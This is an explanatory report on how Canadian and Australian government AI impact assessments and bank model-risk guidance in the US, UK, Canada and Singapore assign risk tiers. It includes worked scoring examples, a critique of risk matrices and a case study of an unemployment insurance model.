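At every level, a department's duties include getting legal advice, testing and monitoring the system, and giving clients a way to challenge a decision. From Level II up, it must also carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how a project affects people of different sexes, ages, ethnic backgrounds and abilities.

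The biggest step is from Level II to Level III. At Level II the system may refuse an application without anyone reading it, as long as the applicant gets reasons. At Level III a person has to make the final decision, and the head of the department has to approve the system. In a programme with hundreds of thousands of applications, having a person make each final decision could remove most of the saving that justified the system. A team that scores near 50% therefore has a strong reason to want a slightly lower score.

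The draft also proposed requiring notice, staff training and a particular official's approval for systems at Level I, the lowest level. The 2023 text required none of these at that level.

### A one-point difference in mitigation

The mitigation score affects the level through a single rule. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its raw score. If it earns less, it deducts nothing:

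$$\text{current score} = \begin{cases} 0.85 \times \text{raw score} & \text{if the mitigation score} \ge 0.8 \times 77 = 61.6 \\ \text{raw score} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose two departments build similar systems, each with a raw score of 90, and one has a single extra mitigation point.

| | First department | Second department |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 90 (53%) | 90 (53%) |
| Mitigation score | 61 (79.2%) | 62 (80.5%) |
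| Deduction | 0 | 13.5 |
| Current score | 90 (53%) | 76.5 (45%) |
| Level | III | II |

Only the first department must have a human make every final decision, although the two systems have the same risks and almost the same safeguards.

This threshold is unusual because the 62nd mitigation point lowers the score by 13.5 risk points and no other mitigation point lowers it at all. A department with 20 mitigation points gets no deduction, the same as one with 61, so a team that can't reach 62 can't improve its score by adding safeguards. A proportional deduction would avoid this. If departments deducted 15% multiplied by the share of mitigation points they had earned, both systems in the example would score 47% and land in Level II. Some other pair of nearly identical systems would still fall on either side of a boundary, as happens with any threshold, but one mitigation point would change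 their scores by only a fraction of a risk point.

The Secretariat may prefer a high threshold because it gives credit only to teams whose safeguards are nearly complete. That would be a good reason if the points reflected how much each safeguard protects people. In an older version of the questionnaire, a department earned two points for letting staff override the system and one for preparing a concept case for the government's IT architecture board. The concept case does very little for someone who receives a wrong decision, but its one point could put a department over the threshold.

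The deduction changes the level only for systems that score a little above a boundary. If percentages are rounded to the nearest whole number, these are systems with raw scores of about 44 to 50, 86 to 100 and 128 to 150, which make up roughly a quarter of all possible scores. The ranges widen towards the top because the deduction is 15% of the raw score, so good mitigation answers can lower the level across a wider range of scores at Level IV than at Level II. A system that scores above 150 stays at Level IV however good its mitigation, and no system can drop two levels.

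One assessment by Public Services and Procurement Canada only just qualified for the deduction, with a mitigation score of 37. It apparently covers the AI assistant that the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* describes as a way to clear the backlog of federal pay cases. The department probably used an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had a maximum of 46 mitigation points, so the threshold was 36.8. The deduction lowered the impact score from 54 to 46, but both scores are in Level II on that version's 126-point scale. A later version of the department's assessment has 38 mitigation points and the same result.

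### Do safeguards count or not?

The Secretariat also states that taking the measures a level requires "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". This seems to contradict the deduction, which lowers the score because of safeguards.

The two rules apply at different times. The deduction covers safeguards that the department reports in the questionnaire. The resulting level then determines what else the department must do, and meeting those requirements doesn't lower the level. This is sensible because otherwise a department at Level III, for example, could assign officials to make the final decisions, declare the risk reduced, and drop to Level II, where it would no longer need the officials.

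The separation is incomplete. A department can change its level by completing a new assessment with updated information, which it must do before launch anyway. The mitigation questions also overlap with the controls that the directive requires from Level II upwards. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes mitigation questions on a Gender-based Analysis Plus of the data, staff training on the risk of trusting a system too readily, and whether the system can produce reasons for its decisions. A department could therefore adopt these measures because its first assessment came out at Level III, report them in the second, reach 62 points and finish at Level II. It would keep the measures, but a human would no longer have to make the final decision.

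At the design stage, a team answers mitigation questions about what it plans to do, such as whether it "will" have a process to test its data for bias. In the later version, it answers whether it has one. Planned safeguards can therefore lower the first score, and the second assessment is supposed to reveal any that the team didn't put in place. If a team drops a safeguard after launch, the score stays wrong until the next review, and the department chooses how often to hold reviews.

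The level thus combines inherent and residual risk, but it mostly reflects inherent risk because safeguards can lower the score by at most 15%. Even the raw score includes some controls, such as whether the department has measures to keep personal information accurate and a non-automated alternative if the system fails. Compared with the American hiring guidance, the Canadian rule limits how much a department can gain by describing its safeguards generously.

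### Unknown answers

The Secretariat tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since a team that doesn't know whether it has an audit trail gets no credit for one. But the lowest score on a risk question means the lowest risk, so the same rule can understate a system's risk. For example, a team with a true raw score of 90 that couldn't answer questions worth six points would record 84, which is just under 50%, and move from Level III to Level II.

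The instruction is easier to defend at the start of a project, when much is unknown. If every unknown answer received the maximum score, nearly all projects would begin at a high level and teams would plan for controls they didn't need. But the instruction also applies to the final assessment, when a department's inability to answer a risk question is arguably a risk in itself. Giving unknown answers the maximum score in the final assessment would give teams a reason to find the answers.

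The 2025 revision deals with part of the problem. A department can now answer "unsure" when asked whether its training data represents the people it serves or contains biases that could lead to discrimination, but it must explain why. Outside readers can then at least see what the department doesn't know, which would be hidden if the team had picked the safer answer.

### Who checks the answers

From Level II upwards, a department must have outside experts review the system and must publish the review or a summary. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers should first confirm the level by checking the questionnaire against the available evidence. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. Reviewers also look at the data, the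 model and the plans for explaining decisions, but they don't have to reproduce the system's results.

Peer review is a stronger check than anything in the American system, where an agency official can take a use out of the upper tier by making a written finding. But the department picks the reviewers and may pay them, although the Secretariat lists payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest. Level I systems also get no peer review, even if a system is rated Level I only because the team understated its risks.

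Departments can ask the Secretariat's staff for help with their assessments, but they don't have to. Benoit Deshaies, who worked on the assessments at the Secretariat, told Kaye that their quality had improved over five years but was still uneven, and suggested that they were more robust when departments consulted his team. IT departments often completed the early ones. Deshaies thought that technical staff without a background in law or human rights might be poorly equipped to judge a system's effects on people, the subject of many of the questions. The 2024 draft would have departments send the Secretariat a summary, before each system goes live, of how it meets the directive.

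### An unemployment insurance model at Level I

One published assessment, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, shows how much depends on the answers. It covers a machine-learning model for Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment insurance. When an employer sends new information about someone's past job, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. There are about 300,000 of these recalculations each year, and during the pandemic the number passed 1.7 million. For claims that have ended or gone dormant, the model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the "no change" cases and have officers work on the others.

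The raw score was 30, and the mitigation score was 29 out of 46, too low for a deduction. On the 126-point scale that seems to have applied at the time, a raw score of 30 is 24%, or Level I. Three more risk points would have raised it to 26%, or Level II.

Of the 30 points, 18 came from questions about data, mostly because the model uses personal information from several sources and connects to other IT systems. Only nine came from questions about impact. The department answered that the model would have little or no effect on claimants' rights, health and economic interests, that the stakes were not very high, and that the clients were not particularly vulnerable. The last answer is surprising for a programme that supports people who have lost their jobs.

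The explanations do little to support the scores. The department pasted the same paragraph, about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload, under six questions, including one about why the effect on people's rights would be small. The paragraph doesn't mention rights. The department also answered that the system would interface with other IT systems, which added four risk points. Later it answered that the system was closed, with no connections to others, which earned a mitigation point. These answers are hard to reconcile, although losing the mitigation point wouldn't have changed the level.

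The answer about economic interests matters most. The department wrote that the model accurately identifies claims with no change 90% of the time, and that the worst case is a claim that deserves a higher benefit but gets classified as "no change". The 90% could mean that nine in ten of the claims the model marks "no change" really have none. Closing 100,000 claims marked "no change" would then close 10,000 by mistake, including some where the government owes the claimant money. The 90% could also mean that the model finds nine in ten of the claims that truly have no change, in which case the figure doesn't show how many claims the model closes by mistake.

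The department described the system as partial automation, in which the model supports an officer. That description fits the claims that officers examine. But when the department closes a claim because of the model's prediction, the model's decision is effectively final, because no officer does the recalculation unless the claim turns up in a random spot check or the claimant asks about the file.

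There is still a reasonable case for a low level. These claims were already in a backlog, so claimants who were owed money weren't getting it before the model arrived either, and the model may bring forward the cases where a payment is due. An officer can also reverse a mistaken closure. But claimants are likely to ask for a reversal only if they know that something happened to their file, and at Level I the rules of the time didn't require the department to tell anyone that it used an automated system. The low score therefore removed the notice requirement that one of the main safeguards depended on. It also removed the requirement for peer review, in which an expert would probably have asked what the 90% meant.

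The 2025 revision would make this assessment harder to repeat. Departments now rate the effect on people whom a system wrongly includes or overlooks, and such errors are the worst case for this model. Departments must also say whether the programme serves "equity denied groups", a question that replaces the one about vulnerable clients. If it does, they must name the groups and describe how they will prevent harm to them.

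### The published record

Because the department published every question, answer and point for the unemployment insurance model, a reader can add up the score, find the contradiction and work out how far the system was from Level II. The entries in the US inventory rarely allow that. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer whom Kaye interviewed, has criticised the assessments, but he and his colleagues also use them to learn how the immigration department's systems sort their clients. For one triage tool for youth work permits, the department also published its Gender-based Analysis Plus, which Tao called "unheard of in terms of public disclosure". Lawyers learned from it that travel history and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants.

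Few assessments have been published. In spring 2024, five years after the directive took effect, The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* reported 18. Kaye counted 22 that August, nearly half of them from the immigration department. By contrast, the federal register of AI systems released in November 2025 has 409 entries, all of which Das and Ahmed (2026) analysed.

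The gap between 22 and 409 overstates any failure to comply. The register came out more than a year later, and many of its entries may fall outside the directive because they have nothing to do with administrative decisions. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials assembled this first version from existing material, including the published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. To measure compliance, someone would have to go through the register and decide which systems make or support decisions about clients. If a department wrongly concludes that its tool does neither, it won't fill in the questionnaire, and there will be no score to check.

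## Australia's government: a grid of likelihood and consequence

Australian federal agencies use a grid to rate each AI use case as low, medium or high risk. For each of eight kinds of risk, an official judges how likely it is and how bad it would be, and the cell where the two judgements meet gives the rating. The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating for the use case.

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which writes the federal government's rules for digital technology, published the assessment tool in December 2025 with version 2.0 of its policy on responsible AI. According to the DTA's *Implementation* page, version 2.0 took effect on 15 December 2025 and replaced version 1.1, from September 2024, which left each agency to decide how to govern individual uses of AI. The policy binds federal departments and most other core agencies, but excludes defence and the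 intelligence agencies.

Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start assessing new uses of AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requirements give them until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing uses. Neither deadline has passed, so nearly all the evidence on how well the tool works comes from a 2024 pilot.

### Which uses an agency must assess

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) tells an agency to assess a use if any of these statements is true:

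- The use, misuse or failure of the AI could cause more than insignificant harm to people, organisations, the environment or the collective rights of cultural groups.
- The AI will "materially influence" administrative decisions.
- The public may deal with the AI directly, or feel significant effects from its output, without human review.
- The AI uses personal, sensitive or security-classified data by design.
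- The DTA has told agencies to treat the use as an elevated risk.

"Materially influence" covers more than the American phrase "a principal basis". If a caseworker stops a benefit mainly because of a missing payslip but also considers a fraud score, the score probably materially influenced the decision. The data criterion is wider still, because it applies whatever the AI does with the data. The DTA intends to exclude incidental uses, such as grammar checkers and web searches with AI features. It also names seven areas that call for extra care, including recruitment, policing and health, but a use in one of them is not automatically high-risk.

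Early experiments are exempt if they do not commit the agency to anything, put anyone at risk of harm, or create privacy or security risks. For general-purpose products such as Microsoft Copilot, the Digital Transformation Agency lets agencies assess each use separately or treat the product as one use case and apply the rules for its riskiest use. Either approach should cover a manager asking Copilot to compare job candidates, which the American laboratory's single entry would not.

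### The scales and the grid

The eight kinds of risk are reduced access to government services, unfair discrimination, stereotyping, harm to people, businesses or the environment, loss of privacy, security problems caused by the data, security problems caused by the AI system, and damage to public confidence in government. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* describes five levels of consequence for each. The table below gives shortened descriptions for two of the eight.

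| Consequence | Unfair discrimination | Security problems caused by the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Negligible cases, caught before they cause harm | Software bugs and similar flaws, promptly fixed |
| Minor | A small number of people affected, with the impact kept small | Limited exploitation of weaknesses |
| Moderate | Noticeable harm to certain people or groups | Unintended access or leaks in a contained part of the system |
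| Major | Major, tangible harm to individuals and several groups | Major breaches that expose large amounts of data |
| Severe | Systemic discrimination that harms much of the population | Widespread breaches that endanger national security or public safety |

The grid below comes from the 2024 pilot version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*. The percentages come from the agency's *Risk consequence rating advice* for the pilot.

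| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (91% and above) | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Likely (61–90%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible (31–60%) | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (5–30%) | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare (under 5%) | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

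Taking the highest of the eight ratings prevents several minor concerns from outweighing one serious one, as they can in a point score. Officials who are unsure between two ratings must choose the higher, whereas Canadian departments give an unknown answer the lowest score.

Applied literally, the grid would require a full assessment of almost every use. Nearly all software has bugs that somebody finds and fixes, so an insignificant security problem is almost certain, and the grid rates that combination of likelihood and consequence as medium. Officials in the pilot evidently did not apply the grid so literally, because they ended about half of their assessments at the first stage.

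The tool's definition of inherent risk also differs from the usual one. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* instructions, officials assume that "existing baseline or standard controls" are in place and leave out only new ones. If an agency's staff already check all AI output, it can count those checks when it rates a new tool. An agency that introduces the same checks for the same tool cannot count them, so its inherent rating may be higher even though the public is equally protected. The consequence scale also builds in a control, because whether discrimination is "insignificant" depends partly on somebody catching it in time.

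The pilot included a ninth kind of risk that the current table omits, the AI's influence on decisions. This influence can still bring a use within the policy, but officials now have to rate its results under other headings, such as discrimination or harm to people.

### An application summariser, from inherent to residual risk

Suppose an Australian agency wants to use the application summariser from the earlier examples. The agency must assess the tool, which uses personal data and may influence who gets a job. The ratings below are invented.

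| Risk | Inherent rating | Residual rating |
|---|---|---|
| Access to services | Rare, insignificant: Low | Not listed |
| Discrimination | Possible, major: High | Unlikely, major: Medium |
| Stereotyping | Unlikely, minor: Low | Not listed |
| Harm to people | Possible, moderate: Medium | Unlikely, moderate: Medium |
| Privacy | Unlikely, moderate: Medium | Rare, moderate: Low |
| Security (data) | Unlikely, minor: Low | Not listed |
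| Security (system) | Unlikely, minor: Low | Not listed |
| Public confidence | Possible, moderate: Medium | Unlikely, moderate: Medium |

The discrimination rating determines the overall risk level. The official estimates a 40% chance that the summaries leave out more from applicants who trained overseas, which counts as "possible". Losing interviews this way could be "noticeable harm" (moderate), which would make the use medium-risk overall, or "major, tangible harm" (major), which would make it high-risk. The official is unsure which applies, so picks the higher rating.

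If any risk is rated above low, the agency can carry out the full assessment, drop the idea, or change the AI tool's scope or function until every risk is low, for instance by having it check only whether each application is complete. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Threshold assessment* guidance for the pilot also let a team reach a low rating by changing its planned controls. The DTA's *Threshold assessment outcome* page for the current assessment tool no longer offers that option, so a team can't avoid the full assessment by promising a human check.

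The full assessment covers fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, transparency, contestability, human-centred values and accountability. The agency has to define fairness, because treating individuals alike can conflict with getting similar results across groups. The guidance also suggests setting a measurable standard and planning what to do if the tool doesn't meet it. An agency that buys its model should find out how the supplier evaluated it, including the test data and benchmarks used, and how the supplier handles new versions. It should also ask whether a model trained mostly on American data suits Australian conditions. For a summariser, that could mean checking whether it recognises Australian qualifications.

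In section 12, the agency lists every risk it rated medium or high, describes the controls and explains how they changed the rating. It then gives one overall residual rating, following the Digital Transformation Agency's *Use case review and next steps* guidance. Suppose the agency tests the summaries on past applications, makes recruiters read each application before rejecting anyone, and deletes the data after each hiring round. The chance of discrimination falls to 10%, and the overall residual rating is medium.

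Because the inherent rating was high, the agency still has to:

- report the use to its accountable official, with the reasons for the rating, the proposed controls and the residual risks;
- put the use under a designated board or a senior executive;
- report the use to the DTA once it decides to deploy it;
- review the use at least every 12 months.

The medium residual rating removes none of these duties. If the inherent rating had been medium, the agency would only have had to consider using a board or senior executive. In Canada, by contrast, a good mitigation score can cut the risk score by 15% and so lower the level. The Australian rule is better in this respect, because a lapse in the controls can't leave a dangerous use in a tier with little monitoring. But the policy's requirements for high-risk uses set no maximum residual rating, so the board or executive has to decide how much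 remaining risk is too much.

The example also shows that some improvements don't change a risk's rating on the grid. The chance of harm to people fell from 60% to 15%, but the rating stayed at medium. In the UK toolkit's version of this example, the same change halved the score from 12 to 6. On the Australian grid, a control that only makes a major harm less likely can never lower the rating to low, because even a rare major harm is rated medium.

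### Cox's objection

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that such grids have mathematical faults that careful users can't remove. Each cell covers a wide range of probabilities and losses, so very different risks get the same rating. Cox calculated that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. A grid can also rank the smaller of two risks higher.

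In an invented example, a grid multiplies a likelihood rank by a consequence rank, each from 1 to 5. A likelihood under 5% scores 1, and one from 20% to 50% scores 3. A loss of $10,000 to $50,000 scores 2, and one above $1 million scores 5.

| Risk | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of losing $10 million | 1 × 5 = 5 | $100,000 |
| 30% chance of losing $50,000 | 3 × 2 = 6 | $15,000 |

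An organisation that worked through its risks in order of score would address the one with less than a sixth of the other's average loss first. This mistake is even worse if the organisation particularly wants to avoid ruinous losses.

Cox found that grids do worst when the most frequent harms are the mildest and the rarest are the most severe. In that case, he wrote, they can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than chance would. Many office uses of AI probably fit this pattern, producing clumsy sentences every day and a disastrous error once in several years.

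The Australian grid assigns a rating to each cell instead of multiplying. In the example above, if the $10 million loss counts as severe and the $50,000 loss as minor, the grid correctly ranks the first risk (medium) above the second (low). But it can still rank other risks in the wrong order. If a $60,000 loss counts as moderate, a 95% chance of one is rated high and the 1% chance of losing $10 million is rated medium, even though the expected loss is $57,000 for the former and $100,000 for the latter.

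Cox also objected that different people can rate the same risk differently. The Australian likelihood scale invites this because it refers to the "foreseeable future" without giving a period or saying whose risk to count. Suppose each applicant has an independent 1% chance of losing an interview because of a bad summary. For any one applicant this is "rare", and with a moderate consequence the rating is low. Across 300 applicants, the chance that it happens to at least one is

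$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

which is "almost certain", and the rating is high. An official could defend either answer.

### What can be said for the grid

Cox's comparison depends on knowing the probabilities and the losses, and an agency often knows neither for a new use of AI. It has no record of how often a particular model leaves out a nursing licence, and losing a job interview has no obvious monetary value. A calculation of expected loss would also rest on guesses, and its precise-looking answer might make them harder to notice than a grid would. Supporters of grids, such as the consultancy RSM, usually argue that grids let leaders compare risks easily and talk openly about how much risk to accept.

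The Australian tool also requires officials to write down a reason for each rating and the assumptions behind it. Cox himself advised using grids only with careful explanations of the judgements in them. If the official in the last example writes "1% per applicant" rather than only "rare", an approving officer can see the problem and ask how many people will apply.

The grid also has a simpler purpose than the ones Cox criticised most. An agency uses it only to decide whether an AI use needs a full assessment and senior oversight, not to divide a budget among hundreds of risks. The most harmful mistake is to rate a serious risk low, and the grid never gives a low rating when the official has recognised the consequence as major or severe. Ranking a medium risk above a high one would matter less, since both get the full assessment, though the medium one may miss the annual review.

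These points justify using the grid as a first filter, but not treating a medium residual rating as evidence that the controls work well. The rating can stay the same whether a control removes most of a risk or almost none of it. An agency would learn more by recording a range, such as "between 5% and 40%", and narrowing it as results come in.

### What the pilot found

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) tested a draft with 21 volunteer agencies between September and November 2024. According to the *Context, data and rationale* page of its evaluation, the agencies assessed 43 use cases. Of these, 22 ended at the first stage and 14 went further, and the agencies didn't say how far the other seven went. Only two uses were rated high-risk. None of the longer assessments was finished, and none got through legal review, which usually takes legal teams at least several weeks.

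The evidence that the exercise was useful comes from 23 survey responses. About two-thirds of respondents said the tool had revealed risks that existing processes would have missed, and 41% said it had led to changes in the project. Half said officials had asked for more information before approving the project, which suggests the officials were reading the assessments. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, but the reported project changes are more concrete evidence than favourable opinions of the form would be.

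The ratings caused the most trouble. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Findings and recommendations* reports that 43% of survey responses listed the risk assessment as a challenging section. Some participants said that officials "don't know what they don't know" about how AI can cause harm. The DTA acknowledged that agencies may have rated some riskier uses low because they were unfamiliar with the risks, and so never put those uses through the longer assessment. It could not say how often this happened because it studied how agencies filled in the tool and did not check whether their answers were right.

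The DTA blamed part of the difficulty on a rule that officials had to count planned controls in the first rating, which meant judging a risk and its remedy together. The current tool drops that rule. The DTA also said it would work on more objective criteria, but the consequence descriptions in the 2025 guidance repeat the pilot's almost word for word, so "noticeable" and "major" are as hard to tell apart as before. A better test would be to give several teams the same use case and compare their ratings.

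The tool was also slow to use. Completing the document took one to five working days in 70% of the responses, and over 20 in one case, which involved more than 20 officials. New South Wales has since chosen a different method for its own agencies. Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* explains that, under the state's revised framework, an agency's answers to 16 questions determine both the risk level and a list of mandatory checks. The state says this replaces "lengthy, subjective self-assessments", and iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reports that it could cut the time from days to under half an hour. Officials still have to judge how to answer the questions, but they no longer choose the rating themselves.

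## Banks: tiers that decide how hard a model is checked

Banks have rated their models by risk for longer than governments have rated their uses of AI. They call the practice model risk management. A bank lists its models and rates each one by how much depends on it and how easily it could be wrong. The rating determines how thoroughly and how often the model undergoes validation, a check by someone other than its builder.

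The practice developed around statistical models, such as those that estimate a borrower's chance of default, because mistakes in them are expensive. Suppose a bank lends $10,000 to each of 50,000 people, and its model predicts that 2% will default. If 2.6% do, the bank has 300 more bad loans than it planned for. At a loss of $6,000 each, the error costs $1.8 million, and the bank may not notice for a year or more because borrowers take time to stop paying.

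### The American guidance, old and new

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7, which was the standard text for fifteen years. In it, they told banks to keep an inventory of their models, have independent people validate them, and review each one at least once a year. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes substantial spending on validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures, and adds that banks, especially small community banks, seem to have applied the guidance more rigidly than the regulators intended.

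On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance lets each bank decide when to validate its models, and a bank that departs from the guidance will not face "supervisory criticism" for that alone. Criticism can still follow if poor model management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law (KPMG, 2026).

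Under SR 26-2, a bank first judges a model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much business depends on the model's output, measured for instance by the size of a loan portfolio. The regulators generally treat models that manage financial risk or help meet regulatory requirements as riskier than models with other purposes. The bank then considers what the regulators call "inherent risk", the uncertainty that comes from a model's assumptions, complexity and data. This is narrower than the usual meaning, which also counts how bad the consequences would be, so a complicated model has high inherent risk under SR 26-2 even if nobody relies on it.

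If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may do little more than record it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. Watching for those conditions matters for tools like the meeting summariser in the earlier example, which became risky only when a manager began using it to appraise staff.

### Generative AI is outside the American text

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine learning. For example, it applies to a formula that predicts from twelve numbers whether a loan applicant will default, but not to a language model that reads the applicant's bank statements and drafts a recommendation.

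The regulators had some reason to wait, because much of the validation they describe compares a model's estimates with what later happened, and a drafted paragraph often has no later event to compare it with. But the lack of mature checking methods doesn't make a tool safer. The definition of a model also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, even if that software is authorised to start payments.

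Banks still have to control these tools, and the same footnote leaves the choice of controls to their ordinary risk management. KPMG reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones. An article in the trade newspaper American Banker argues that, until then, bankers have to sort out most of the concerns themselves. It cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025. That is weak evidence about banks, because the figure covers every industry and starts the year before ChatGPT appeared, when there must have been few such lawsuits.

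### Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore

Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), took the opposite course. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025) defines a model broadly enough to include anything that uses AI to turn input data into results. The previous version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, as the law firm DWW points out, so a chatbot that produces text now seems to count. The new version takes effect on 1 May 2027, which gives institutions just under 20 months' notice. OSFI says in its accompanying letter that it had proposed twelve months and that institutions had asked for three years.

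OSFI is also the clearest of these regulators about which kind of risk determines the tier. A bank must base the rating on inherent risk in the usual sense, meaning risk before controls. OSFI does not expect residual risk to "drive the primary governance and oversight of models", though it wants senior managers to see both inherent and residual risk so they can judge the effect of controls. Unlike a government department, a Canadian bank therefore can't lower its rating by reporting good safeguards.

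In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement *SS1/23*, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), sets out five principles and took effect on 17 May 2024. A bank assigns each model to a tier according to its materiality and complexity, and riskier models get more controls and more frequent validation, as the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars' *Model risk management* explains. The statement applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, the cushion that a bank must hold against losses. An error in one of those models can leave a bank with too little capital, which is a good reason to start with these firms. But a new online bank that calculates its capital with the standard formulas could make every lending decision with machine learning and still fall outside the statement.

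The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued AI-specific guidelines for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, they cover generative AI and AI agents. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Tan also reports that MAS will consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

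Under the November 2025 draft, institutions would rate each use, system or model on at least impact, complexity and reliance, before and after controls, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*. The draft grouped this assessment with the inventory, ahead of the controls on developing and running AI. If the final guidelines keep that order, institutions will have to rate their AI a year before they must apply the controls that depend on the ratings.

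| Text | Who it covers | When it applies | What the rating depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Since April 2026 | Exposure and purpose, together with the model's own uncertainty |
| UK, SS1/23 | Firms that use their own models to calculate capital | Since May 2024 | Materiality and complexity |
| Canada, E-23 | All federally regulated financial institutions | From May 2027 | Materiality and the model's weaknesses, before controls |
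| Singapore, AI guidelines | All financial institutions | In two phases, October 2027 and October 2028 | In the draft: impact, complexity and reliance |

### Whether complexity should raise the tier

All four texts give complexity some weight, and part of the industry objects. ASIFMA (2026), which represents financial firms in Asia, argued in its response to the Singapore draft that risk arises from how a firm uses AI, how heavily it relies on AI and what the effects could be. It urged caution about making complexity a main factor in the rating.

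MAS had proposed complexity as one of three dimensions, not as the main one. But the objection has merit if a bank adds up points, for example by scoring each dimension from 1 to 3 and putting totals of 6 or more in the top tier.

| | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that routes internal mail automatically | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Simple formula that suggests credit limits, which an officer confirms | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

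The mail router gets the thorough validation, although its worst error is a letter on the wrong desk.

Complexity still matters because it affects how long an error can stay hidden. A validator can read a twelve-line formula in an afternoon and spot a wrong sign, but can't read a neural network that way. A bank could therefore set the tier by impact and reliance, and use complexity to choose the kind of check, such as reading the formula or running thousands of test inputs through the neural network. SR 26-2 is compatible with this, since it ties the rigour of testing to complexity as well as materiality.

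### A credit-scoring model and a staff chatbot

Suppose a Canadian bank applies E-23 to two models. The first scores applicants for personal loans, and the bank relies on those scores to lend $500 million a year. The second is a chatbot, built on an outside supplier's language model, that answers employees' questions about the bank's procedures. OSFI doesn't prescribe the number of tiers or the depth of review for each, so the details below are invented.

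| Step | Credit-scoring model | Staff chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality | High: large portfolio, direct effect on customers | Low: internal help only |
| Weaknesses | Moderate: many inputs, trained on past borrowers | High: can invent answers, and the supplier can change it |
| Rating | High | Medium |
| Validation | Six weeks by a separate team, including tests on loans the builders never used | Three days by one reviewer, using 200 questions with known answers |
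| Approval | Model risk committee | Head of the department that owns the tool |
| Monitoring | Monthly comparison of predicted and actual defaults | Monthly sample of answers |
| Next full review | After one year | After two years, or when the supplier changes the model |

For the credit model, the central test compares predictions with results. The model predicted 1,000 defaults among 50,000 borrowers, and 1,300 occurred. If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is

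$$\sqrt{50{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 31$$

If borrowers defaulted independently, the extra 300 defaults would be almost ten standard deviations above the prediction, far too many to blame on luck. But a recession can cause thousands of borrowers to lose their jobs at once. So the validator would also check whether the borrowers the model scored as riskiest still defaulted most often. If so, the bank can probably keep the model and raise all its estimates. If not, it may have to rebuild the model.

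This test can't reveal every error, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model that wrongly refuses good applicants can therefore look accurate for years. To find such errors, a validator can compare refusal rates across groups or study borderline applicants whom the model rejected but an officer approved.

The chatbot has no defaults to count. Suppose it gets 6 of the 200 test questions wrong, an error rate of 3%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.4% to 6.4%. If employees ask 5,000 questions a week, they would get between 70 and 320 wrong answers. The bank might accept that for questions about booking leave, where a mistake is easy to fix.

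The bank should not accept this once employees start asking whether a particular customer qualifies for a payment deferral, because a wrong answer could then lead to someone losing their home. OSFI expects a bank to update the rating after a material change in a model's use. The department that owns the chatbot will notice such a change only if someone reads the questions as well as the answers.

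Regulators elsewhere would treat the same two models differently. In the United States, SR 26-2 would cover the credit model but not the chatbot. In Singapore, the guidelines would cover the chatbot, and the credit model if it uses AI.

### Builders, challengers and auditors

Banks usually divide responsibility for a model among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The first line is the business unit that builds or uses the model. The second is the risk management staff, including the validators, who challenge the model. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two did their jobs.

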